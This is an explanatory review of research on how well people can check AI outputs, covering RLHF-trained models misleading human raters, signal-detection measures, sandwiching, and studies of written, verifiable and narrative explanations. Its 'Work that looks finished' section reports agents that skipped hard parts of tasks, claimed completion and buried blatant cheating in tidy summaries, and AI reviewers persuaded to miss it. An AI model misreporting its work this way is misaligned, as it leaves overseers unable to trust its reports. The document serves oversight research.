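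Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, later examined the code and reported serious faults in the set-up. During training, the stories given to the model were cut so short that about 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what was left. The reward model did not see the stories at all, so it could not tell whether an answer was right and could only reward convincing arguments. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short.

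Chandna and colleagues re-ran the version with general preferences, using a newer model, restoring the full story and having the model reason before answering. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and they saw no sign that the model was gaining reward at the expense of accuracy. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it still did not fall as reward rose. They did not repeat the part with human reviewers or retrain the programming model. The original paper's first author told them that human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other sources of information.

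The criticism weakens the claim that ordinary training has this effect. It casts less doubt on the measurements of the reviewers, who did accept more wrong outputs from the trained models. The experiment is best read as evidence of what happens to people's judgement when a model has been rewarded for being convincing and had little opportunity to be correct. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they question how often standard training leads to misleading behaviour.

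Some later evidence points the same way as the original paper, though it measures something different. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF training raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to more than 80%. In a marketplace test, it also increased all four kinds of misleading language the researchers counted, including unverified claims and "paltering" (using true statements to give a false impression). These results show that ratings and misleading language can rise together, but not how many false claims people accepted.

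Mitchell and colleagues describe how the problem might reinforce itself. People who have to approve an agent's actions all day stop paying close attention, which the field calls "approval fatigue". If developers treat these approvals as evidence of success and train on them, the next agent may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, and reviewers will then look even less closely. The steps are plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues don't measure whether this happens.

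### Work that looks finished

The Redwood researcher thinks that something like this has already affected the models he uses. He mainly used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often leaving them to work alone for long periods on very hard tasks, and he says that such use makes the problems more common. The models often skipped the difficult parts of a large task and then reported that they had finished. They tended to list at length what they had done, sometimes with check marks, and to mention the gaps briefly or not at all. His best guess is that this comes from the way developers grade hard-to-check tasks in training.

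He often asked a second AI to review the work. This helped, but the reviewing AI was much more likely to miss cheating if he didn't tell it to look for cheating and to say what kind. Even then, it sometimes missed the cheating because the first AI's report had persuaded it. These were AI reviewers, so the finding doesn't show how often people would make the same mistake.

He did describe missing problems himself. Several agents had tried different ways to improve a score, and he asked a model to compare their methods and combine them. One of the methods was blatant cheating. A careful reader could have worked this out from the model's summary, but the summary did not draw attention to it, and he wasted time on the combined version. When he asked the model about cheating, it immediately told him. In another case, he asked to see samples from a set of test questions and got a tidy display of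 them. The model did not mention that the questions gave away part of their own answers until he asked whether there were any issues.

Redwood Research's examples are one person's experiences, with no count of how often each thing happened. He gave about a 70% chance that the particular problems he described would be greatly reduced within a year. But he thought it very likely that similar ones would remain on tasks where even experts disagree about what good work looks like.

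### Knowledge, time and suspicion

Even a reviewer with enough expertise and time may miss a fault because she doesn't suspect anything is wrong. Too little expertise, too little time and too little suspicion often occur together, but each needs a different remedy.

Programmers with more knowledge fixed more of the silent defects in the Python experiment. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so people don't seem to learn to catch these errors just by using the tools. An explanation could help reviewers who lack knowledge if it teaches them something they can use to judge the output. But even the advanced programmers missed more than 40% of the defects, in short programs they could presumably read.

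With three minutes per story question, most of Wen and colleagues' reviewers could not have checked every claim against the text, however well they read. They needed something that led them quickly to the relevant passage. Time seems less important in the Python experiment, where participants moved on once the checks had passed and they were satisfied. Those who missed a defect had spent about six minutes on the task, and ten more minutes would have helped only if they had seen a reason to keep looking.

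Participants lacked a reason to be suspicious, and a general feeling that something might be wrong was often not enough to find the problem. In the 23 cases of general checking, they looked for errors without a particular one in mind. The clinic manager could spend a whole day checking ordinary bills this way. Asking "What happens if an appointment runs past midnight?" would take her a minute, and she already knows what the answer should be. A critic or a checklist of past mistakes can supply that kind of question.

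A reviewer who expects a fault may reject correct work or spend hours looking for a fault that isn't there. Greater knowledge usually doesn't cause these problems. When the Redwood researcher once asked an AI to review something for issues, it took the request as a hint that there was one and kept asking him where it was, though there was none. People may react in the same way to a warning, so an experiment that shows them only faulty outputs would make any warning look good.

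## Written explanations: informing or persuading

Language models explain their wrong answers about as fluently as their right ones. An explanation that informs reviewers helps them accept right answers and reject wrong ones, while one that only persuades them makes them accept more of both. Counting how often people agree with the machine doesn't distinguish the two.

### Two rates and the distance between them

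The *correct acceptance rate* is the share of correct outputs that reviewers accept, and the *false acceptance rate* is the share of wrong outputs they accept. An aid clearly helps if it raises the first and lowers the second, but many aids move both in the same direction. Suppose the clinic manager accepts 70% of sound programs and 40% of faulty ones when she sees only the programs. When each program comes with an explanation, she accepts 85% of the sound ones and 60% of the faulty ones. She now accepts more of both, so it isn't obvious whether the explanations have taught her anything.

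*Discrimination* is how well she tells right outputs from wrong ones, separately from how willing she is to accept. The usual measure of it is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

d′ = z(correct acceptance rate) − z(false acceptance rate)

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Without the explanations, the manager's d′ is 0.52 + 0.25, or about 0.8. With them it is 1.04 − 0.25, also about 0.8, so she has become more willing to accept programs but no better at judging them.

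The formula assumes that every output makes some impression on the reviewer, and that she accepts the ones that look good enough. Right outputs look better on average, but the two groups overlap. d′ is the distance between the two groups' averages, divided by the spread of impressions within each group. As a simplification, the formula also assumes that the impressions in both groups follow bell curves of the same width. A reviewer who accepts right and wrong outputs equally often has a d′ of 0. One who accepts 95% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones has a d′ of about 2.9.

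Accuracy alone can hide the difference. If a machine is right 95% of the time, someone who accepts 90% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones will make the correct decision 86% of the time, even though her d′ is 0.

### Sandwiching

Calculating either rate requires knowing which outputs were right, which a reviewer with a competence gap doesn't know. *Sandwiching*, a research design that Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 and Bowman and colleagues developed, avoids this problem within an experiment. Researchers choose a task at which a model is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get reliable work from the model using any technique except consulting experts or anything experts have written. Experts take part only at the end, when they mark the results.

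Cotra asks, as an example, whether people with no medical training could get a language model to give only sound medical advice without consulting a clinician or medical textbook. If a technique keeps succeeding on tasks where experts can check the results, that is some reason to rely on it where they can't.

Bowman and colleagues simplified the design for their experiment with exam and story questions. Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and answer keys replaced experts. The model's help raised participants' average score from 57% to 75% on the exam questions and from 49% to 77% on the story questions. The model's best scores alone were 66% and 67%, respectively.

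Their confidence rose too, but it matched their accuracy better on the story questions than on the exam questions. With the model's help, their average confidence on the story questions was 75%, close to the 77% they got right. On the exam questions it was 80%, 5 points above their accuracy, although without the model they had been slightly underconfident. When pooling the group's votes gave near-certainty in an answer, that answer was right 88% of the time on the story questions and 81% on the exam questions.

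A likely reason is that participants could check the model's claims about a story. Some asked for a quotation and looked for the passage. Its paraphrases also often included a detail, such as a "radium gun", that they could search for. On the exam questions they had much less to check against, and the researchers saw people accept false claims that sounded confident and plausible. The results are only suggestive, because each task had just four participants, who also learned the right answer after every question.

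### Eight exam problems

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested several kinds of written explanation in a similar way. The problems were in mathematics, physics and chemistry and came from a very hard entrance exam for India's engineering institutes. The participants were high-school graduates who knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each saw eight problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

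The researchers assigned about 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answers. Another also saw the *reasoning trace*, the text that R1 produced before answering, and a third saw a summary of the trace. A second model wrote explanations for the other two groups, one-sided for one group and two-sided for the other, with up to 250 words for each side. The researchers told the model to explain in the one-sided version why the answer was correct, even when it was wrong.

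The paper gives the two acceptance rates, from which d′ follows.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 0.16 |
| One-sided explanation | 74% | 58% | 0.44 |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% | 0.39 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 0.57 |
| Two-sided explanation | 68% | 47% | 0.54 |

People who saw only the answers could barely tell the right ones from the wrong ones. People who also saw an explanation, whatever its kind, did better, but even the best groups accepted about half of the wrong answers.

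The paper's figures don't support its abstract's claim that the two-sided explanation is "the only condition that genuinely improves" people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw the full trace and people who saw two-sided explanations were both correct in 60.4% of their judgements, and the full-trace group had a slightly higher d′. The group that saw summaries also accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones than the group with no explanation, although the paper describes the two-sided group as the only one that did both. The summary group's margins were smaller than the two-sided group's.

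The trace also seems a poor example of an explanation that persuades without informing. Compared with people who saw only the answers, those who saw the trace accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers and no more of the wrong ones. The one-sided explanation is a better example because it also raised acceptance of wrong answers, but only by 4 points, compared with 14 for right answers.

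All of these differences are uncertain. If we treat every judgement as independent, each d′ in the table has a margin of error of about ±0.36, so the difference between 0.54 and 0.57 is too small to mean anything. Palod and colleagues compared every other group with the two-sided group, using a regression that allows for differences between people and between problems. Of the twelve comparisons of people's judgements, two were statistically significant. People who saw only the answers judged less accurately than the two-sided group (p = .032), and people who saw one-sided explanations accepted more wrong answers (p = .017). Accuracy did not differ detectably between the trace and two-sided groups (p = .933). They did not test the trace against the answer alone, the comparison that the claim about "only" depends on.

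Simpler comparisons in the same paper are less favourable to the two-sided explanation. Accuracy was 7.3 percentage points higher with it than with the answer alone, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.6 to 17.0, so the data are compatible with no advantage. The same is true of its 11-point advantage over the one-sided explanation in rejecting wrong answers. Four of the eight problems were the same for everyone, so differences between the groups on those four could not come from problem difficulty, but the paper does not report those results separately.

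The paper reports results by how well participants said they knew each problem. Where they said they could not solve it, the case closest to a reviewer with a large competence gap, people who saw only the answer were correct 47% of the time. The figure was 51% with a one-sided explanation, 57% with a two-sided explanation or a summary, and 59% with the full trace. The two-sided explanation did best where people thought they might solve the problem given more time (64%, against 47% with the answer alone). Where people said they knew the answer immediately, those who saw no explanation were correct 80% of the time, and those who saw a two-sided one 62%. Each group had 25 people, and dividing their judgements into three categories leaves very few in some, so the pattern may not replicate.

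In the paper's example of a two-sided explanation, R1 gives the right answer to a calculus integral. The case against that answer mostly lists slips that somebody could have made, such as getting −1 instead of 1 at an intermediate step, which would lead to a different option. The reader can recheck that step, but the list doesn't show that anybody made the slip. A model can list possible slips for any answer, so such a list may make people more cautious without helping them tell which answers to doubt.

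### When the machine is usually right

Palod and colleagues made half of the answers wrong because people who trust everything look like good judges when the machine is nearly always right. Many reviewers work with machines that are right much more often than half the time. Suppose a machine produces 1,000 outputs, 950 right and 50 wrong, and reviewers accept and reject them at the rates in the experiment.

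| Shown with the output | Right outputs thrown away | Wrong outputs accepted | Share of accepted outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review, accept everything | 0 | 50 | 5.0% |
| Nothing | 376 | 27 | 4.5% |
| One-sided explanation | 247 | 29 | 4.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 323 | 26 | 3.9% |
| Full reasoning trace | 238 | 27 | 3.7% |
| Two-sided explanation | 307 | 23 | 3.5% |

With two-sided explanations, reviewers would catch 27 of the 50 wrong outputs but also reject 307 correct ones, more than eleven for each error caught. The outputs they accepted would be only slightly more reliable than unreviewed ones.

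People who knew that the machine was usually right would probably be more lenient, but that wouldn't make them better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. If reviewers with a d′ of 0.54 accepted 95% of the right outputs, they would also accept about 87% of the wrong ones. They would reject 48 right outputs to catch 7 wrong ones, and 4.6% of what they accepted would still be wrong. Reviewers with a d′ of 2.9 would also reject 48 right outputs but would catch 45 wrong ones.

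Even a weak ability to tell faulty outputs from sound ones can be useful if rejecting an output only means sending it to a specialist. The reviewers with two-sided explanations would send on about 333 outputs, including 27 faulty ones. Choosing 333 outputs at random would find about 17 faulty ones. Whether finding ten more faults justifies the reviewers' time depends on how serious a fault is and whether a specialist is available.

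### What people called helpful

After each judgement, Palod and colleagues asked participants whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes 83% of the time for the one-sided explanation, 72% for the two-sided one, 64% for the summary and 57% for the full trace. The full trace was rated lowest but had the highest d′ of the four.

The one-sided explanation could not have shown people how R1 reached its answer, though they felt they had learned this from it. A different model made up the justification afterwards from the problem and R1's answer, without seeing any of R1's reasoning.

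The paper's percentages also imply that when people found a trace helpful, they accepted most answers, whether right (55 of 62) or wrong (43 of 51). When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 20 of 38 right answers and only 11 of 49 wrong ones. Nearly all of the trace's value therefore came from cases where people said it had not helped. Perhaps they had noticed that the reasoning was confused, and confused reasoning more often led to a wrong answer. But they rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called it unhelpful because they had already rejected the answer.

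Two-sided explanations showed the opposite pattern. People who found them helpful accepted 53 of 73 right answers and 30 of 66 wrong ones, while people who found them unhelpful did no better than chance. A developer who chose the explanations users liked best would have picked the one-sided kind, which led people to accept the most wrong answers.

### Does the trace show how the model got there?

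Reasoning traces are appealing partly because they look like a record of how the model arrived at its answer. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), separates three qualities that people tend to confuse. An explanation is *faithful* if it reflects the computation that produced the answer, *plausible* if it seems coherent and understandable to people, and *useful* if it helps them do what they are trying to do. An explanation can have any of these qualities without the others. For example, the one-sided explanations in the exam experiment were plausible but could not have been faithful.

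Researchers disagree about whether traces are faithful, and the evidence is mostly discouraging. Palod and colleagues cite studies in which models did not always follow their own traces, and others in which a correct trace was only loosely related to a correct answer. Most people also see something closer to a summary than to the raw trace, because that is what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show them. In the experiment, the summary helped less than the trace it came from, though that difference too is within the margin of error.

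Faithfulness matters less than one might expect for judging a single output. If a trace contains a derivation, every step holds, and the steps lead to the answer given, then the answer is right whether or not the model used that derivation. The reader has to check that the steps lead to that answer, because a model can give a good argument and then a wrong answer.

Faithfulness matters when the reader can't follow the steps and treats the trace as evidence of careful work. She may see that a method was tried, questioned and confirmed, and conclude that the answer is probably right. In the calculus example, R1's trace includes a doubt about whether a property it has used is always valid, followed by a second derivation of that property. Carlsmith calls this kind of evidence process-focused, and it is weak if the text doesn't describe how the model reached its answer. A reader who can't check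 the derivation can't tell whether the doubt and the confirmation affected the answer.

### Explanations that let people check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that most research on explaining AI has wrongly focused on showing how a system reached its recommendation. According to Fok and Weld, this may help engineers find faults in the system or predict how well it will work elsewhere, but it rarely helps someone decide whether a particular recommendation is right. For that, the explanation has to let the person verify the answer.

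They illustrate the point with a maze. An AI system says that there is a path from the entrance to the exit, and a person must decide whether to believe it. Without an explanation, she can only trust the system or solve the maze herself. If the system highlights a path, she can trace it to see whether it goes through a wall. She can then correct the system's mistakes even if it is less accurate than she is. This works better for some answers than for others. If the highlighted path goes through a wall, the explanation is wrong, but the answer may still be right because another path may work.

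By comparison, a system that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime might list the facts that counted most, such as age and previous convictions. The list may describe the calculation accurately, but it doesn't show whether this defendant will reoffend. A judge becomes more confident if the facts match what she already believed, and if they don't, Fok and Weld think she will often explain away the difference. At best, the list shows that the system relied on something absurd, and she can disregard its prediction.

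To support the thesis, they sorted 29 earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people verify the answer, and by whether people and AI together did better than either alone. The explanation allowed verification in five experiments, and the combination did better in all five. In the other 24, where the explanation did not allow verification, the combination did better in only three. In those three, people working with the AI did just as well when they saw only its recommendation and its confidence.

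This striking pattern depends on how Fok and Weld classified the explanations. They proposed the thesis and also judged which explanations allowed verification, and there is no sign that they did so without knowing the results. Some cases are debatable. Two of the experiments gave people written reasons for answers to multiple-choice questions about long texts. Fok and Weld decided that the reasons allowed verification in the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, where participants could question the model, but not in the other. This may well be correct, but a critic could say that the success of the first experiment influenced the decision. Fok and Weld also say that verifiability is a matter of degree, which is reasonable but makes the thesis harder to refute.

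Their standard of success is also stricter than an improvement in d′. An explanation can help people tell correct work from incorrect work and still leave them far less accurate than the machine. With a machine that is right 95% of the time, reviewers who saw two-sided explanations would decide correctly about 67% of the time, much less often than someone who accepted everything.

The exam experiment fits the thesis only loosely. Palod and colleagues designed it so that people could not verify the answers themselves, yet d′ was higher with every kind of explanation. This is compatible with the thesis, since a high-school graduate who could not solve an integral might still notice a slip in the algebra. The improvements were also small enough that chance could account for some or all of them.

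### What checking costs

An explanation that makes checking possible helps only people who check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat checking as a choice. A person can accept the AI's answer without effort, do the task alone, or use the explanation to check the answer. They theorize that people weigh the effort of each option against what they stand to gain, though not always consciously.

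The theory suggests why so many experiments had found that explanations did not reduce *overreliance*, which is accepting a machine's output when it is wrong. In one experiment, people answered questions about a short passage, and reading the AI's explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage. In another, people judged the nutritional content of a meal from a photograph. The AI's explanation gave an estimate for each ingredient, and these estimates were about as hard to assess as the one for the whole meal. Because the explanations saved no effort, people had little reason to use them.

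Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the theory in five studies with 731 people, who had to find the exit of a maze with advice from a simulated AI system. In easy mazes, people relied on wrong advice as often with an explanation as without one. In harder mazes, the explanation reduced this overreliance because following a suggested path was much less work than finding one. The reduction was greater when the explanation was easier to read. People also relied on wrong advice less when they earned more for a correct answer. In the last study, people assigned a higher monetary value to explanations that were easier to follow and to explanations for harder mazes.

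This is encouraging because it means overreliance isn't a fixed weakness of human thinking. However, everyone in these studies could follow a line through a maze, so the studies only show when people who are able to check will make the effort. A bonus might persuade the clinic manager to read a ten-page account of the billing program, but she still couldn't tell whether the code matches the account.

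Another approach is to keep the same explanation but make people think before they use it, for instance by making them wait for it. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which such measures led people to accept fewer wrong predictions but also fewer right ones. That looks more like a lower willingness to accept predictions than a better ability to tell right ones from wrong ones. Participants also did best in the conditions they liked and trusted least.

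### Documents within reach

If Fok and Weld are right, people should benefit most from material that lets them verify an answer, and if Vasconcelos and colleagues are right, people should use that material when it is easy to reach. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) partly tests both predictions. In the study, 208 people assessed an AI system's verdicts on eight claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Every verdict came with a percentage for the system's certainty and two documents that participants could open with a click on the same screen. One group received no further explanation, another received a written explanation of the verdict, and a third received an explanation of why the system was more or less certain.

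One claim was that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without generating as much energy as it took to build. The system judged this false. According to its explanation, the claim came from a quotation taken out of context, and the original passage also included the point that a good site could recover the energy "in three years or less". The reader could open the document and find those words.

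Participants used the system's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong, which gives a d′ of about 1.0. The d′ was close to 1.0 in all three groups, and the kind of explanation had no detectable effect on whether people used the verdict. Nearly two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Participants named the documents as a basis for their decision more often than anything else.

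Of the people without an explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. The explanations seem to have saved people some reading without making their decisions noticeably worse, as one would expect if people weigh the effort of checking. In earlier experiments that Warren and colleagues cite, only 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to outside websites. More people probably opened the documents here because they were on the same screen, although the task was also about checking facts.

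The study doesn't show that the documents improved people's discrimination, because every group had them. Testing that would require another group that saw the verdicts and explanations without any documents. The d′ of 1.0 is hard to compare with the 0.57 from the exam problems, because judging a claim about windmills is very different from judging an integral. Participants also faced a different choice, whether to use the verdict or "do more research", so someone could turn down a right verdict without thinking it was wrong. With only eight claims, one or two unusual ones could have affected the result.

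During testing, the researchers first asked people whether each claim was true or false, with no time limit. The first three people concentrated on the documents and paid little attention to the AI system, since they could answer without it. The researchers then changed the question and set a five-minute limit. When people can easily judge a claim from the documents, they may need help finding the documents more than they need a verdict.

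Even with the documents, people still relied on superficial signs. Warren and colleagues had left out the names of the sources and told participants to treat them as reasonably reliable, but some still tried to guess a source's quality, most often from whether it used statistics. The certainty percentage also influenced participants. They used 63% of the verdicts with high certainty and 47% of those with low certainty, even though the researchers had balanced the claims so that certainty did not indicate whether a verdict was right.

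People who trusted the system more relied less on the documents. The relationship was fairly weak, but it means the people most likely to accept a wrong verdict were somewhat less likely to use the evidence against it. Warren and colleagues warn that an explanation could also mislead people by quoting real documents selectively. Their participants seemed fairly alert to this, but they had only two documents per claim to compare with the explanation. With longer or more complicated documents, a reader could confirm every quotation and still not know what the explanation had left out.

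## Stories as explanations

Readers given a list of reasons or a set of quoted documents have to work out how they fit together. In a narrative explanation, the writer has already connected the reasons into one account. This makes the explanation easier to follow, but it also gives readers fewer chances to notice that a part is missing or doesn't fit.

### What a story adds to a list

The clinic manager might get a list of what the billing program does: it reads the appointment book, looks up the price and adds a charge to the patient's account. Or she might get a story in which a receptionist books Mr Lund for 10 a.m. on Tuesday. The program calculates from the entry's start and end times that he needs 40 minutes. That is the length of a standard visit, so it charges him the standard fee. On Friday he gets a bill for one visit and pays it.

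The story puts the steps in order and presents each one as leading to the next. It has people and an ending that suggests nothing more needs explaining. Flowerree (2024), in *Reasoning Through Narrative*, similarly defines a narrative as an information-rich story that unfolds over time and contains persons, objects and at least one event. An explanation also needs causes. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) takes this condition from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, who held that earlier events explain a later one only if they are causally relevant to it. A hat that Mr Lund wore on Tuesday could therefore appear in the story without being part of the explanation.

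Information is much easier to remember when a story connects it. In *Narrative Stories as Mediators for Serial Learning*, Bower and Clark (1969) gave students 12 lists of ten unrelated nouns. Some students made up a story around each list, and the others studied the lists in their own way for the same length of time. When later asked for all 120 words, the students who had made up stories recalled 93% of them, and the others recalled 13%. In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) cite research suggesting that people without expertise take in narrative explanations faster than scientific descriptions.

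A story should help a reviewer most when the output is too long to keep in mind. The billing program might have forty files, and the manager can't read any of them. She can follow Mr Lund from booking to bill and learn that the visit length comes from one part of the program and the price from another, and that a mistake in the first will cause a mistake in the second. A list of what each file does would contain the same facts, but she would have to find the connections herself.

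However, the students in the memory experiment made up their stories, and the stories still helped them remember. So a false account of the billing program could be as memorable as a true one.

### A field experiment on health proposals

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, tested written rationales on people doing real screening work. They ran the experiment with MIT Solve, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology programme that supports social enterprises, and randomly chose 48 of the 531 proposals in its 2024 competition on fairer access to healthcare. The screeners were 72 experts (staff, reviewers and others affiliated with MIT Solve) and 156 non-experts, mostly business undergraduates. Each person decided which of 10 to 30 proposals should go on to the next stage, with a timer set to two and a half minutes for each.

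Each screener worked under two of three conditions. In one, they had no AI advice. In another, they saw whether GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, recommended passing or failing the proposal on each of five criteria. In the third, they also saw a rationale of around 200 words. Three criteria were objective, such as whether the project had at least reached the prototype stage, and two were subjective, such as whether the proposal was good enough to be worth an outside reviewer's time. GPT-4 recommended passing 20 of the 48 proposals.

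The reported pass rates and differences give the share of decisions that agreed with GPT-4 in each condition.

| GPT-4's recommendation | No AI advice | Bare recommendation | Recommendation and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail on objective criteria | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Fail on subjective criteria | 24% | 44% | 56% |

Screeners who saw a rationale followed recommendations to reject on subjective criteria 12 percentage points more often than those who saw only the recommendation (p = .006). The two conditions did not differ significantly on objective criteria. Experts and non-experts responded similarly to the recommended rejections, so knowing the field did not seem to protect people from a persuasive rationale.

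One plausible reason for the difference is that a screener can check the application to see whether a prototype exists, however well GPT-4 has written about it. She can't look up whether an idea is good enough, so she has less evidence to weigh against the rationale. The researchers also recorded mouse clicks for most of the screeners. When GPT-4 gave a rationale for failing a proposal on objective criteria, screeners who clicked more were more likely to overrule it. Looking closely may have led them to disagree, or they may have already disagreed and looked for reasons to support their view.

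### Was it right to follow the advice?

We can't tell this from the table, because there is no known correct answer to whether a health project deserves a second look. The team also set the passing score so that GPT-4 would reject more than half of the proposals, as the organisers wanted, and they call this threshold somewhat arbitrary. With a different threshold, GPT-4 would have rejected a different set of proposals, and the same screeners might have seemed more or less compliant.

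Independent judges' opinions of the proposals are the closest thing to a measure of quality. In a supplementary analysis, Lane and colleagues found that people with bare recommendations chose better proposals than people who had no advice or who saw rationales. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), a later paper by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, covers 3,002 decisions and reports that AI advice, with or without rationales, beat unaided screening, but that rationales again brought no improvement over bare recommendations.

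*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), a trade-press article, reports that a newer version of the research is less favourable to rationales. Recommendations without rationales improved decisions, but those with rationales did not. People who saw rationales rejected more proposals that an independent expert panel would have advanced and were less likely to overrule GPT-4 when it was wrong.

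The three accounts differ on whether people do better with rationales than with no advice, but none finds rationales better than bare recommendations. However, the expert ratings are opinions, and GPT-4 rejected only 28 proposals in total, so a few disputed ones could change the result substantially. The result suggests that the rationales made people more compliant without improving their judgment.

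The 2025 paper attributes the extra compliance to how persuasive and how consistent across criteria the rationales were. It suggests that screeners used coherence as a shortcut for deciding whether to believe the advice.

### Why coherence is weak evidence

Adding detail often makes a story more coherent, but it can only lower the probability that the whole story is true. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman called Linda as an outspoken former philosophy student who was deeply concerned with discrimination. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second fits the description better, and 85% chose it. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second can't be more probable than the first.

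The rule behind this is:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A)

The last term is at most 1, so the product can't be greater than P(A). If there is a 5% chance that Linda is a bank teller and, given that she is, an 80% chance that she is a feminist, the chance of both is 4%. Judging the more detailed option more likely is called the *conjunction fallacy*.

Critics have suggested that people take "bank teller" in this question to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. That may explain some of the answers, but not the results of another experiment in the same paper, in which each person saw only one option. The participants were 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and their average was 0.14%. Others estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion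 of Poland and a suspension of US-Soviet relations. Their average was 0.47%, more than three times as high. The invasion made the suspension easier to imagine by supplying a cause.

People make the error less often when they think about numbers of cases. In Tversky and Kahneman's question about heart attacks, 65% of students made it when asked for percentages, but only 25% did when asked how many people out of 100 fitted each description. A reviewer could likewise ask in how many of 100 similar programs every step of the story would be true.

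Suppose a story explaining how the billing program works has ten steps, each 95% likely to be accurate if the earlier ones are. The chance that the whole story is accurate is only about 60%. The program may still produce correct bills even if the story is wrong about how it works. Detail makes a story less likely to be entirely true, but it may make a false one easier to expose because it gives the reviewer more to look up, like the "radium gun" in Bowman and colleagues' experiment.

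A story can also seem coherent because it fits the known facts. *Narrative Persuasion* (Barron and Fries, 2024) reports an experiment in which this fit was a key part of what made a narrative persuasive, and people trying to persuade others tailored their narratives to the facts. Fit can be good evidence when the storyteller didn't know the facts beforehand. For example, a suspect's account is more credible if it matches train times he had no way of knowing. But an AI system explaining its own program has access to the program and the test results, so it can write a story that fits them whether or not the program does what the manager needs.

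### One trial told in different orders

Pennington and Hastie (1988), in *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, showed how much jurors' verdicts depend on whether the evidence is easy to turn into a story. According to their *story model*, jurors build a story of what happened rather than weighing each piece of evidence separately, then choose the verdict that fits the story best. They are more confident in that verdict if the story accounts for the evidence, is coherent and has no plausible alternative.

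About 130 students listened to a summary of a murder trial in which the defendant had stabbed a man and claimed self-defence. Everyone heard the same evidence, but the researchers arranged one side's evidence in the order the events had happened (*story order*) for some students and in the order the witnesses had appeared in court (*witness order*) for others. The table gives the share who voted to convict.

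| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

When both sides used the same order, the choice of order made little difference. When only one side had a story, the conviction rate ranged from 31% to 78%. The order had nothing to do with whether the defendant was guilty, so it must have changed many people's verdicts without giving them a better reason.

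When an AI system gives the clinic manager a connected account of why the program is right, she is in much the same position as the jurors in the 78% group. Her reasons for doubt are likely to be scattered: an odd total last Thursday, a patient who phoned about a bill, a setting nobody has explained. They may point to a serious fault, but she has to connect them herself, whereas the AI system has already connected the reasons for approval.

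### Stories that explain predictions

Researchers have also used language models to turn technical explanations of AI predictions into stories. They usually start with SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the inputs that contributed to it. For a rejected loan application, SHAP might show that the size of the loan counted heavily against the applicant and her savings slightly in her favour. For their "XAIstories", Martens and colleagues gave GPT-4 such figures and asked for a plausible, fluent story of at most eight sentences.

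More than 90% of the members of the general public they surveyed found the stories convincing. In a test with loan applications, people also answered questions about the AI's decisions more accurately with a story than with a SHAP chart. The stories improved understanding, but the graded questions were about how the AI had reached its decision. The researchers also asked people which credit decision they would make, but had no correct answer to grade the responses against. They did not test whether people could tell a good prediction from a bad one.

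Their survey on image recognition used only images that the AI had misclassified, because the explanations for correctly classified ones were trivial. In more than 75% of cases, participants found GPT-4's story about how the AI had reached its wrong answer at least as convincing as the one they had written themselves. A reviewer who didn't know that the answer was wrong might accept it because the story was convincing.

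In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) measured how accurately 320 people judged whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Each participant made 20 decisions with predictions from the language model GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Some saw only the prediction, and others also saw an explanation that was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive.

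The explanations made no detectable difference to accuracy (p = .44). People followed the predictions significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none. In an exploratory analysis, their reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as their reliance on right ones. The researchers had expected more persuasive explanations to make people less accurate, but found no such effect. Extremely persuasive explanations raised reliance less than neutral ones, perhaps because people found the exaggerated language off-putting. Unlike most reviewers, participants learned the right answer after every decision.

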